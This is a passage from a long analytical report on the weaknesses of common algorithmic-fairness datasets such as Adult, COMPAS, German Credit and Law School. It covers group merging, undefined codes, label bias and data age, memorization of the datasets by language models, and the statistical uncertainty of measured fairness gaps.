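The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids most uses of data about religion or health unless an exception applies. In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act limits what employers may ask about disability. These laws make new datasets harder to collect, but they explain little about what is missing from the old ones. The GDPR took effect in 2018, decades after the German Credit loans and two years after ProPublica released the COMPAS data. It also protects data about racial and ethnic origin in the same way as data about religion, so it can't explain why researchers have so much data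 on race and none on religion.

Adult has no religion column because the US Census Bureau doesn't ask about religion. The Bureau's director decided against a religion question for the 1980 census, citing the separation of church and state and the risk that controversy would reduce public cooperation. Congress then banned mandatory questions on religion in October 1976. The ban doesn't cover voluntary surveys, including the one Adult comes from, but according to Pew Research Center (2010), the Bureau has chosen not to ask about religion in those either.

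Research on race cannot fully make up for the missing data on religion. Religious communities often share an ethnic background, but Simson and colleagues argue that religious and ethnic discrimination can compound each other. American racial categories are also a poor substitute for religion. When the Census Bureau collected the Adult data, it counted people of Middle Eastern and North African origin as white, so any disadvantage that Muslims from those regions faced would be averaged into the figures for the group that papers treat as privileged.

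Disability raises a different difficulty because it covers many conditions. A blind applicant and an applicant with a speech disorder may face different obstacles, but a single yes-or-no column would treat them as the same. Simson and colleagues think that researchers have probably put other attributes first, partly for fear of oversimplifying. They argue that fairness research could still help detect bias against disabled people and find its causes.

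The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, allows more organizations to process sensitive data, including data on religion and health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception had covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, but now also covers other companies and public bodies that supply or use AI. They must first establish that artificial or anonymized data wouldn't be enough. They may not pass the data to anyone else, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The exception will help organizations test their own systems, but it won't produce public datasets, because a benchmark has to be shared and kept.

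Some of the people whom such tests are meant to protect oppose the change. In its *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026), the European Disability Forum (EDF) agrees that developers must find and correct bias, but objects that organizations can now use data about disability without consent and would largely decide for themselves when they need it. EDF warns that disabled people could end up supplying valuable data, such as recordings of sign language, without choice or payment. The objection is to the lack of consent and control, so it doesn't apply to datasets that people join voluntarily. Simson and colleagues recommend data donation campaigns and partly artificial datasets that don't expose anyone's details. However, volunteers may differ from other people in the same group, so donated data would have its own selection problem.

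### Groups that researchers remove

Even when a dataset includes a group, researchers often remove it before training a model. Simson and colleagues studied this in the 69 papers that used COMPAS. For 59 of these, they could reconstruct what the researchers had done with the file's six racial categories:

| Treatment of race in COMPAS | Papers |
|---|---|
| Discarded some groups | 38 |
| Merged some groups | 20 |
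| Kept all six groups | 1 |

Of the 59 papers, 53 used only two groups. Most often, they kept Black and white defendants and discarded everyone else. This removes 894 of the 6,172 people in the filtered file, or 14%: 509 Hispanic, 343 "Other", 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. Only the paper that used the full data kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) read 60 papers from a leading fairness conference and found a widespread lack of justification for the racial categories used. The problem persisted in August 2026, when *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* compared white with non-white people on Adult, but only white with Black defendants on COMPAS.

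### What merging hides

Merging keeps everyone in the data, so it can seem the more careful option, but it can hide a gap completely. Suppose a model makes these (invented) predictions for a majority and two minorities, B and C:

| | People | Positive predictions | Share | Difference from majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | |
| Group B | 400 | 100 | 25% | −5 points |
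| Group C | 200 | 80 | 40% | +10 points |
| B and C merged | 600 | 180 | 30% | 0 |

The merged difference is the average of the two separate differences, weighted by group size:

$$\frac{400}{600}\times(-5) + \frac{200}{600}\times 10 = 0$$

A paper that compared the majority with everyone else would report perfect demographic parity, although the shares for B and C are 15 points apart. A fairness intervention that used the merged group would have nothing to correct.

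An intervention can also close a merged gap without helping the group that needs it most. If B and C both start at 20%, the merged gap is 10 points. Raising C to 50% while leaving B at 20% brings the merged share to 30% and the measured gap to zero.

The white and non-white split in Adult is a milder case. The share of people with high incomes differs by about 10 percentage points between the two groups, but this gap describes neither Black people nor Asians and Pacific Islanders. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) criticizes researchers more generally for treating race as one variable with a handful of values and the groups as interchangeable, which obscures the particular disadvantages of each group.

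The same cancelling can happen when researchers study sex and race separately. Suppose a model gives a positive prediction to 40% each of white men and Black women but only 20% each of white women and Black men, and the four groups are of equal size. The rate is then 30% for men, women, white people and Black people, so the gaps by sex and by race are both zero. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) discusses this problem as "fairness gerrymandering". Researchers could detect it by measuring every combination of sex and race, but not if they have already discarded the small groups.

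### Why researchers prefer two groups

With two groups, a gap is a single subtraction. Six groups have 15 possible pairs, so researchers need a rule for combining them. A common one takes the largest rate minus the smallest:

$$\Delta = \max_i r_i - \min_j r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the rate for group $i$. Proofs and algorithms are often simpler for two groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* develops its theory for two groups and extends it to more in an appendix. The extension has to allow for the possibility that the groups with the largest measured gap aren't the ones with the largest true gap. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that looking at one attribute at a time is not effective, then defines its own fairness measures for one attribute with two values, "for simplicity".

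Simson and colleagues recommend that authors state explicitly whether a method works with more than two groups. A year later, they compared seven fairness interventions on a large collection of datasets for *Bias Begins with Data*, but had to merge the groups into a majority and a minority because some of the methods accept only two groups.

A better reason is statistical. In a group of 11 people, one more positive prediction raises the rate by 9 percentage points, so the largest and smallest rates will often come from the smallest groups by chance. Methods designed for many groups have the same problem. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) enforces fairness only for subgroups above a chosen size. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) mentions the partial remedy of starting from a prior assumption about each group's rate. In the simplest version,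 this means adding a few imaginary people. If a model flags none of 11 defendants, the raw rate is 0%, but adding one flagged and one unflagged person makes it 1 in 13, or 8%. The estimate is steadier, but the smaller the group, the more it depends on the assumption.

Small group size justifies caution about the 11 Native American defendants in COMPAS, but it hardly justifies removing the 509 Hispanic defendants. Researchers who use German Credit routinely measure a gap for a smaller group, the 190 borrowers aged 25 or under.

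Small samples sometimes leave researchers little choice but to merge racial groups. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) evaluates software that reviews requests for health insurers to approve treatment. Race was missing for 86.9% of the 7,166 cases, which left 757 white patients and 164 non-white ones. Splitting the 164 by race would have produced very uncertain estimates, but the merged figure can't show whether the software treats each minority equally well.

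Privacy is another possible reason for leaving out small groups. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that the smallest subgroups were the most vulnerable to membership inference, an attempt to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. This is a good reason to take care when publishing new data or models, but it doesn't justify removing people from COMPAS, since anyone can already download the original file with their names in it.

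New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias, and its rules deal with small groups more openly than most papers do. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets auditors leave a category out of the main calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data. They must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, according to the *National Law Review*. Under a 2% threshold, researchers using COMPAS could leave out Asian and Native American defendants, but not Hispanic defendants, who make up 8%.

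### Where the data come from

Most fairness datasets describe people in the United States. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson and colleagues report that nearly 60% of the 44 tabular datasets they collected come from there. That figure counts different versions of the same data separately. For example, all four German entries are versions of the same 1,000 loans, and ten of the American entries come from one newer census survey. Counting each source once and leaving out artificial data gives 19 sources, of which ten (53%) are entirely American, so repeated versions don't explain the skew.

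In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) independently got a similar result. They searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets for tables suited to predicting a good or bad outcome for a person. Of the 22 they found, 14 were American, three European and one Asian, and none came from Africa or Oceania. They attribute this imbalance to American influence and to differences in privacy law and culture, which make European data harder to obtain.

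The skew also limits which protected attributes researchers can study. American data use American racial categories and have no column for caste, a major basis of discrimination in India. Researchers therefore can't use the standard datasets to test whether a fairness intervention that works for Black and white Americans also works for castes. When Simson and colleagues tried to assemble a collection with no more than one dataset per country, they found only ten, one of which was artificial.

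## Do the next most popular datasets have the same faults?

Fabris and colleagues found that the most common tabular datasets after Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were Communities and Crime, Bank Marketing, Law School and Credit Card Default, each appearing in 11 to 26 articles. Some papers use them to cover more areas of life. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025), for example, adds Bank Marketing and Communities and Crime to COMPAS and German Credit. Critics have examined these four much less closely than the first three, so a shorter list of known faults doesn't mean the data are better.

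| | Communities and Crime | Bank Marketing | Law School | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A row is | A town or city | A client whom a bank telephoned | A law student | A credit card holder |
| Place | US | Portugal | US | Taiwan |
| Period | 1990 and 1995 | From 2008 | 1991–96 | 2005 |
| Rows | 1,994 | 45,211 | 20,798 | 30,000 |
| Label | Violent crime rate | Agreed to a term deposit | Passed the bar exam | Defaulted the next month |
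| Protected attributes in use | Share of Black residents | Age, marital status | Race, sex | Sex, education, marital status |

### Communities and Crime

Each row of the Communities and Crime dataset describes a place rather than a person. It combines figures from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and the FBI's 1995 crime counts, according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009). The label is the number of murders, rapes, robberies and assaults per 100,000 residents. Michael Redmond compiled the file, and Fabris and colleagues say it was meant to help police departments find communities similar to their own. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) wrongly lists the contents as "1,994 crime records".

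A fairness gap on this dataset is therefore a difference between groups of towns. In a larger version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), populations range from 10,005 to 7.3 million, but each place is one row. The notes to that version also repeat the FBI's caution that the crime figures are too simple to judge communities by, since a town with many visitors, for instance, will have more crime per resident.

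To compare groups, researchers have to sort communities into categories by racial share, and the file's scaling makes this easy to get wrong. Redmond rescaled every column to run from 0 to 1, where 1 covers every value more than three standard deviations above the mean. Le Quy and colleagues follow earlier papers in splitting the communities at 0.06 on the column for Black residents, and describe the 1,038 places in the upper group as dominated by Black people. But 0.06 is the column's median, and the median community in the unscaled file is only 2.9% Black, so a town where 4% of residents are Black would count as a Black community. They also read 0.5 on the column for children living with two parents as 50%, when it corresponds to about 64%.

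*A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* (2019) counts a community as a minority one if its value for Black residents exceeds 0.5. The paper's 1,993 rows suggest that it used the rescaled column, in which case the threshold is a Black population share of about 26%, not 50%. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) keeps the share as a continuous number, so it needs no threshold.

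The police survey covered departments with at least 100 officers and only a sample of smaller ones, so 1,675 of the 1,994 communities lack police data. Le Quy and colleagues, like others before them, drop every column with missing values, which removes nearly everything in the file about policing. The share of officers in drug units, which also comes from the survey, is listed as having no missing values. More than half of its values appear to be zeros, and many of these probably mean "unknown", but a model will process them as "no drug officers".

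The label has gaps too. Some states disagreed about how to count rapes, so Redmond left out places without a valid crime total, many of them in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan. The larger version seems to keep them, which would explain its 221 extra rows. Police agencies also send the FBI incomplete reports. Targonski (2012), in *Missing Data in the Uniform Crime Reports*, checked and recoded the missing data for 20,067 agency codes from 1977 to 2000. Even complete reports would contain only crimes the police knew about. If residents of some communities report fewer crimes because they distrust the police, the dataset has label bias much like that of arrest records.

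### Bank Marketing

*Bank Marketing* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2012) covers a Portuguese bank's phone calls to sell its clients term deposits, which are savings locked away for a fixed time. About 12% of the clients agreed. The repository offers four versions of the file and dates one of them to between May 2008 and November 2010, though Le Quy and colleagues give 2008 to 2013. No column records sex or race.

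The most serious fault is a column for the length of the last call, which reveals much about the client's answer. Le Quy and colleagues found that 98.5% of clients said no when the call lasted under two minutes, while 48.4% said yes when it lasted over ten. The bank doesn't know a call's length until the call ends, and by then it also knows the answer. R Documentation's *bank*, a manual page for a version of the data, therefore advises keeping the column only for benchmarking and dropping it from any realistic model.

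The column list on the main UCI page omits that warning, and researchers handle the column differently. IBM's AIF360 package drops it by default, while Le Quy and colleagues keep it in their analysis of how the columns depend on each other. Two papers' results on Bank Marketing may therefore come from models trained on very different information. A model given the length of the call probably relies less on age and marital status, so its fairness gap may differ from that of a model a bank could use.

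The UCI page also seems to mix up the versions. Its table describes one column as the day of the week, but its notes describe it as the day of the month. Le Quy and colleagues list it as the day of the week, with values from 1 to 31. The page reports no missing values, although several columns have an "unknown" category.

Even with clean data, it is unclear what would count as unfair in this dataset. A positive prediction leads to a sales call, which not all clients want. The usual age split is also awkward. It puts clients aged 25 to 60, who make up 95.6% of the total, in one group and everyone younger or older in the other, so students are grouped with pensioners. Simson and colleagues nevertheless found the dataset useful for studying how cleaning decisions affect comparisons of methods.

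### Law School

The Law School dataset, like COMPAS, comes from an investigation of inequality. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the LSAT admission test, started the study after reports that examinees of colour were less likely to pass the bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law. The council collected data from 1991 to 1996 on over 27,000 students, about 70% of those who entered American law schools in 1991, according to *Assessing the Potential Impact of a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015). The students reported their own race, whereas in COMPAS the sheriff's office recorded it. As of 2015, nobody had repeated the study nationally.

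Fairness papers use only part of this data, and not always the same part:

| | Rows | Target | White students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Quy and colleagues | 20,798 | Passing the bar exam | 84% |
| *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) | 22,407 | Average grade in law school | 88% |
| *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (2018) | 21,792 | First-year grades | Not given |

Results on "Law School" can therefore concern different students and outcomes. Papers also describe the columns differently. *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* lists average high-school grades among the inputs, but the other papers describe university grades.

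*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) describes the people in its version of the law school dataset as students who took the bar exam. If so, the file leaves out anyone who quit law school or never sat the exam. Le Quy and colleagues call the rows admission records, but the file leaves out applicants whom no school admitted, so it has selective labels.

Some of the grades are also relative to other students at the same law school. An average student at a very selective school gets the same value as an average student at a less selective one, so a model needs information about the school to compare students from different schools.

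The bar exam label is heavily imbalanced, because 89% of the students passed. The pass rate was 92.1% for white students and 72.3% for Black, Hispanic, Asian and other students combined.

### Credit Card Default

The Taiwanese credit card dataset has a realistic target, since a lender would want to know which clients will fail to pay next month. It contains clients' bills and payments from April to September 2005, and about 22% of the clients defaulted. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016) describes its use in comparing six prediction methods.

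The main documented fault is in the codes, as with German Credit, but this dataset's code table is incomplete rather than wrong. The table below compares the UCI definitions with the values in the Hugging Face copy, *credit card clients*.

| Column | Codes that UCI defines | Codes in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 1 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| Marital status | 1 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Monthly repayment | −1 (paid on time), 1 to 9 (months late) | −2 to 8, including 0 |

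The repayment codes matter most. Of the first 100 clients in the file, 57 have a 0 or a −2 for September, and UCI defines neither. Many clients with a 0 had paid only part of their last bill, which suggests what the code means, but the documentation doesn't confirm it. As with German Credit, the missing definitions matter only if the model uses the codes' order or meaning. Treating the codes as numbers ranks 0 as worse than paying on time and better than being a month late, which may not be correct.

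Undefined education codes directly affect fairness results when education is the protected attribute, as in *A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection*. The researcher has to assign clients with codes 0, 5 and 6 to a group or remove them. Hugging Face's page labels 5 and 6 "unknown" and does not explain 0.

Some labels also look odd. Clients 46 and 80 had no bills and made no payments in any of the six months, yet the file lists both as defaulting the following month. A later charge might explain this. The file also contains only people who already had a card, so it has the same selective labels problem as German Credit. One of its inputs, the credit limit, reflects the lender's earlier opinion of the client.

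### What a simple model does with them

Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 70% of the rows in each of the 15 datasets in their survey and tested it on the rest. The table gives their results for these four. They measure equalized odds by adding the two gaps, but the last column gives the larger gap, calculated from the rates they report.

| | Constant prediction | Logistic regression | Equalized odds difference |
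|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime, racial makeup | 93.9% | 96.8% | 44 points |
| Bank Marketing, marital status | 88.3% | 88.6% | 2 points |
| Law School, race | 89.0% | 90.7% | 42 points |
| Credit Card Default, sex | 77.9% | 78.2% | 0 points |

The constant prediction's accuracy is measured on the whole dataset and the model's on one random test set, so differences of a few tenths of a percentage point are not meaningful. On Credit Card Default, the model predicted "no default" for every client. Le Quy and colleagues count the resulting gap of zero among the best fairness results in their survey, but any constant prediction would have achieved it. On Bank Marketing, the model found only about one in six of the clients who said yes, which left little room for a gap in either direction.

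The large gaps need as much care. For Communities and Crime, Le Quy and colleagues define high crime as a rescaled rate above 0.7, which gives 122 high-crime places, only seven of them outside the "Black" group. A test set with 30% of the rows would contain about two of those seven. The model found 44% of the high-crime places in the "Black" group and none of those outside it. (The survey lists these two rates the other way round, but no share of seven or fewer places comes to 44%.) The 44-point gap therefore depends on about two places.

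On Law School, the model's predictions differ by race mainly among students who failed. It wrongly predicted a pass for 89% of the white students who failed and 47% of the non-white students who failed. Among students who passed, the gap was 9 points, so a paper that measures only equal opportunity, which compares students who passed, would miss most of the difference.

### Which faults are general?

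| | Age | Size (rows) | Target | Label | Protected attributes | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1994 | 48,842 | Arbitrary income cutoff | Partly estimated; may describe couples | Outdated race categories | Source unclear until 2021 |
| COMPAS | 2013–14 | 7,214 | Rearrest in place of crime | Label bias; 998 extra recidivists | Very small racial groups | Code for building the table unpublished |
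| German Credit | 1973–75 | 1,000 | Realistic | Selective; too many bad loans | Sex not recoverable | Wrong code table in the old release |
| Communities and Crime | 1990–95 | 1,994 | Crime in places; researchers pick the cutoff | Reported crime only; some places left out | Describe places, not people | Scaled values easy to misread |
| Bank Marketing | From 2008 | 45,211 | Unclear who benefits | 12% positive | No sex or race | Call-length warning easy to miss |
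| Law School | 1991–96 | 20,798 | Varies between papers | 89% positive; selective | Small minority groups | Several conflicting versions |
| Credit Card Default | 2005 | 30,000 | Realistic | Selective; some odd cases | No race | Undefined codes |

All seven datasets are old and poorly documented. None contains records from the past ten years, and a researcher who relies on the most convenient description of any of them can misunderstand the data. The problem extends beyond these seven: when Simson and colleagues assembled their collection of 44 datasets, they excluded 11 others for reasons such as doubtful origins or restricted access. Selective labels are also common, because organizations mostly record outcomes for people they have accepted. Small size is a serious problem mainly for German Credit and Communities and Crime, though even a large table can contain few people from a minority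 group.

Other faults belong to a single dataset, such as the missing cutoff in COMPAS, the mixed-up sexes in German Credit and the use of places as rows in Communities and Crime. Columns that reveal the outcome occur in at least two, COMPAS and Bank Marketing. Researchers can repair some of these faults by dropping a column or using a corrected release, and testing a method on several datasets makes it less likely that one such fault explains the result. Testing on more datasets doesn't help when they all share a fault, as German Credit, Law School and Credit Card Default share selective labels.

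## Does it matter that the data are old and freely available online?

Old public datasets may no longer describe society, may use outdated categories, and may be too familiar to provide a fair test. Familiarity has become a bigger problem now that researchers test language models on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, because these models are trained on web text that can include copies of the datasets.

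### How fast fairness results go out of date

Ding and colleagues studied change over time using the newer American census data they published alongside their reconstruction of Adult. They trained gradient boosted decision trees on 2014 data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested the model on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the demographic parity gap between white and Black people hardly changed. The same happened after each of three fairness interventions, and a model that met demographic parity in 2014 still met it in 2018. The researchers report similar results for other prediction tasks and fairness measures.

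The demographic parity result is less surprising than it looks, because the gap is calculated without the labels. For a fixed model, it changes only when people's schooling, jobs or hours change, which happens slowly across a whole country. Accuracy does depend on the labels, and pay tends to rise with inflation, so each year more people earn over $50,000 when the 2014 model predicts that they don't. Stability in the measures based on error rates is better evidence, because those measures also use the labels.

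Model performance varied more with place than with time. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on data from one state and tested it on the other 49, its accuracy and the gap between groups both changed unpredictably, and a model with no gap in its home state could have one elsewhere. COMPAS may therefore be limited more by coming from a single county than by dating from 2013.

Four years of American incomes are weak evidence about data from 1973 or 1994. Ding and colleagues also compared a model trained on their reconstruction of Adult with one trained on the 2018 data:

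| | 1994 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "low" | 76% | 63% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

They reasonably conclude that neither more data nor social progress automatically reduces such gaps. But the table can't show that the gap grew over time. Both models use a $50,000 cutoff, which was a much more ordinary income in 2018, and the data come from different surveys with different columns.

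Income statistics also change more gradually than some other labels. If a county stops arresting people for possessing small amounts of a drug, the base rate of rearrest can drop within weeks, perhaps more in one racial group than another. The census experiment does not rule out sudden changes like this in COMPAS.

How much the data's age matters depends on the claim. Someone who compares two algorithms on Adult trains and tests both on data from 1994, so neither has to handle changes since then. The comparison can still mislead if the other algorithm would do better on today's data. Ding and colleagues' experiment on time didn't test this, because it tracked gaps rather than rankings of methods. A claim about present-day lending or policing needs present-day data, even if the gap was stable between 2014 and 2018.

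### Categories that have gone out of use

In 1997 the US government dropped the combined Asian and Pacific Islander category that Adult uses and began letting people choose more than one race. Adult records only one race per person, so results on it can't cover people of mixed race as a group. Researchers can merge newer records into Adult's categories, but Adult lacks the detail needed to convert its records to the newer categories.

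Adult's family columns are also dated. The data were collected 21 years before same-sex couples could marry throughout the United States, and one column lists married people as husbands or wives, which reveals their sex. German Credit records whether the borrower had a telephone, which distinguished households in 1973 but hardly would now.

### What language models remember

Researchers had overused these datasets before language models were tested on them. The UCI archive has offered Adult with a fixed set of test rows since 1996. A researcher who tries twenty versions of a method on those rows and publishes the best one has partly fitted the method to them, even without training on them. A language model can be fitted to them more directly, because its training text may contain the rows and their labels.

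Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, distinguish between knowing about a table (such as its column names), learning its statistical patterns, and memorizing its actual rows. In a longer paper with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) used four tests to look for memorization in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

- The header test gives the model the first few rows of the file and asks for the next ones.
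- The row completion test does the same from a random point in the file.
- The feature completion test gives the model a whole row except for one nearly unique value, such as a passenger's name, and asks for that value.
- The first token test asks only for the beginning of the next row.

A model can't guess random values consistently, so passing is strong evidence of memorization. Failing is only weak evidence against it, because the model may have memorized rows that the prompt didn't elicit.

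Bordt and colleagues then gave the models 20 solved examples and asked them to classify further rows, using the original dataset and altered versions of it. One version changed the digits by about 1%. Another also renamed the columns, reworded the categories and left the dataset's name out of the prompt. The table shows results for GPT-4, where "altered" means the renamed version.

| | Random rows completed | Unique values completed | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Logistic regression |
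|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flowers) | 125 of 136 | – | 99% | 95% | 97% |
| Wine | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| Titanic (passengers) | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 | 96% | 80% | 79% |
| Diabetes | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 | 74% | 73% | 78% |
| Adult | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 81% | 79% | 86% |
| Newer census data | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 78% | 77% | – |

The alterations lowered accuracy on the five older tables by about 6 percentage points on average. Titanic accounts for half of the total drop, and GPT-4's large apparent advantage over logistic regression on that table almost disappeared. The models showed no comparable drop on newer tables that they hadn't memorized.

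Adult is unusual in that GPT-4, given the start of the file, reproduced the next seven rows exactly but couldn't complete any random row. It probably memorized those seven because so many online tutorials print them. It had also learned the column names, the typical values and the correlations between columns. The alterations lowered its accuracy by 2 points on Adult and 1 point on the newer census data, so memorization seems to have raised its accuracy on Adult very little.

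Two open models lost more on Adult, 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 4 for Gemma 2 27B. Changing the digits made no difference to either, and the loss came only with the new names and wording. The models may have recognized the dataset without recalling individual people, or the new wording may have been less helpful.

### Newer models and more sensitive tests

*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) found the same pattern on Adult. Gemini 3.6 Flash could repeat rows 2 to 25 of the file word for word, but it completed none of 25 random rows and none of 25 values in the nearly unique column. *Elephants Never Forget* used the survey weight "fnlwgt" as the nearly unique column in Adult, which is one more reason to remove it. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) describes Qwen2.5-32B's familiarity with Adult as exposure rather than strict memorization.

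Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, argue that word-for-word recall is too crude a test of a model's prior knowledge of a dataset. They either hid a fifth of the values in a row and asked the model to choose among five possible completions, or showed it five rows and asked which one was real. They count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing. By this standard, all six models they list had prior knowledge of Adult, and five had prior knowledge of the Taiwanese credit card data. The older tests detected no knowledge of Adult in five of the six models.

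Random guessing is easy to beat, especially on Adult. A model that has never seen the file can infer that a husband is male, and a few examples would reveal that the file codes a bachelor's degree as 13. Silvestri and colleagues treat beating random guessing as weaker evidence than beating guesses based on how common each value is. They didn't measure how much prior knowledge raises a model's scores.

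Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 by removing every example of one class from the prompt and asking it to classify only rows of that class. An ordinary classifier scores zero, because it can't predict a label that is missing from its training examples. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the iris data and a breast cancer dataset. This points to memorization, although a capable model might also infer that the rows belong to a missing class because they look unlike all the examples. Garnelo and Czarnecki recommend making such tests standard practice.

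The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a dataset is to search its training data, which few developers publish. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, could do this for Tabula-8B, a language model trained further on about four million tables from the web. They searched for the test datasets on which the model did best and found some of them in full. They warn that removing duplicate rows isn't enough, since the same records circulate under different column names. Adult appears in the UCI archive under two names.

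Neither Bordt and colleagues nor Silvestri and colleagues tested COMPAS or German Credit. Both datasets have been public for years, so it would be unwise to assume that language models weren't trained on them.

### What memorization does to a fairness gap

These studies measured recall or accuracy, not gaps between groups, but the effect on a gap is easy to work out in simple cases. Suppose a model recalls the correct label for a share $m$ of people and predicts the rest as it would on a new table. Its measured true positive rate is then

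$$\text{TPR}_{\text{measured}} = m + (1-m)\,\text{TPR}$$

If the model would correctly identify 60% of high-earning men and 40% of high-earning women on new data, memorizing a quarter of each group's labels raises these rates to 70% and 55%. The equal opportunity gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. A model that memorized every label would have no equal opportunity gap, but its demographic parity gap on Adult would still be 19.5 points, the difference between the base rates of men and women. If the model memorized a quarter of the men's labels and none of the women's, the equal opportunity gap would instead widen to 30 points.

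A model's familiarity with a dataset could affect the results even if the model doesn't recall the labels. Much of the writing about COMPAS concerns racial bias, so a model that recognizes the table might treat race more carefully than it would in a real court's records. This is speculative, but a test that uses the original column names can't rule it out.

Whether contamination undermines a result depends on which method did better. The language model methods that Li and colleagues tested (April 2026) did worse than the older ones. Recalled labels would have raised the language models' accuracy, so contamination can't easily explain their worse performance. A paper reporting that a language model did better than the older methods would need to do much more to rule out contamination.

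Tenorio and colleagues (May 2026) studied memorization itself. They compared two ordinary small models with VaultGemma-1B, which was trained with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit how much any one training example can affect the model. The test sets had 1,000 people from Adult, 600 from COMPAS and 300 from German Credit, each balanced by group and outcome. The private model was not consistently fairer. Accuracy on COMPAS and German Credit was close to chance, which suggests that these small models had not memorized the labels in a form they could use. The low accuracy also makes the gaps between groups hard to interpret, since a model that guesses at random has no gap on average.

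Differential privacy also protects a famous table less than it protects a private record, because the guarantee covers one training example at a time and weakens with each extra copy. Adult's first rows probably appear on the web thousands of times.

### Models trained only on artificial tables

A logistic regression trained from scratch has no information about Adult beyond its training rows. Some pretrained models come close. TabPFN, for example, learns to predict a missing label from other rows by training on large numbers of computer-generated tables. At test time, it takes a real table's training rows as examples and predicts labels without further training.

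*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (August 2026) uses this approach for fairness. For each artificial table, it picks a random column as the protected attribute and trains the model to predict the label while carrying as little information as possible about that column. The paper tests the model on 120 tasks from the newer census data and 12 from six older benchmarks. The model reduced the fairness gaps by 32% to 75% compared with the strongest similar model, but lost 2% to 11% in accuracy. It can't have memorized the test rows, because it never trained on real data.

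Some pretrained models for tables, such as TabDPT and Tabula-8B, lack this advantage because they learn from real datasets. Developers who train on artificial data can also still choose a design because it does well on the usual benchmarks.

### What a clean test would need

The safest test uses a table that the model can't have seen, either because it wasn't yet public at the model's training cutoff or because its owner restricts access. Even requiring people to register before downloading a dataset may help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 knew the column names of one such credit dataset but showed no sign of having memorized its rows.

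Researchers who have to use a familiar table can first test for memorization, then report accuracy and fairness gaps on both the original and an altered version. They also need to alter an unseen table in the same way, because alterations remove useful meaning as well as clues to the dataset's identity. When Bordt and colleagues replaced all the column names with codes and rescaled the numbers, GPT-4's accuracy on the newer census data fell from 77% to 57%, although it had apparently never seen that table. Without this comparison, a researcher could mistake a drop in accuracy for evidence of memorization when the model just couldn't apply ordinary knowledge about jobs and schooling.

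Other researchers need to be able to download and check a benchmark, so its data can't easily be kept secret. Newly released data can be both public and unseen by existing models, but only for a while. The 2022 census survey that served as unseen data for GPT-4 has been online for years, so a language model released in 2026 may well have trained on it.

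## Are the datasets large enough to show that a method reduces unfairness?

German Credit includes 190 borrowers aged 25 or under, and 110 of them repaid on time. If a researcher sets aside 30% of the rows for testing, the test set will contain about 57 of these young borrowers, 33 of whom repaid on time. Changing the model's prediction for just one of those 33 changes the equal opportunity gap between age groups by 3 percentage points.

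### How uncertain a measured gap is

Sampling error is the difference between a rate measured on a sample and the rate in the population the sample came from. For a gap between two groups, the usual 95% interval extends this far on either side of the measured value:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

For an equal opportunity gap, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true positive rates of the two groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people with a positive label. Suppose a model approves 80% of the 33 good young borrowers and 90% of the 177 good older ones. The gap is 10 points and the interval runs from −4 to 24, so the researcher can't be sure which group the model favours.

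The table applies the formula to the three main datasets, with a 30% test set and plausible rates.

| | Gap measured | People who count, by group | Assumed rates | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | True positive rate | 33 and 177 | 80% and 90% | ±14 points |
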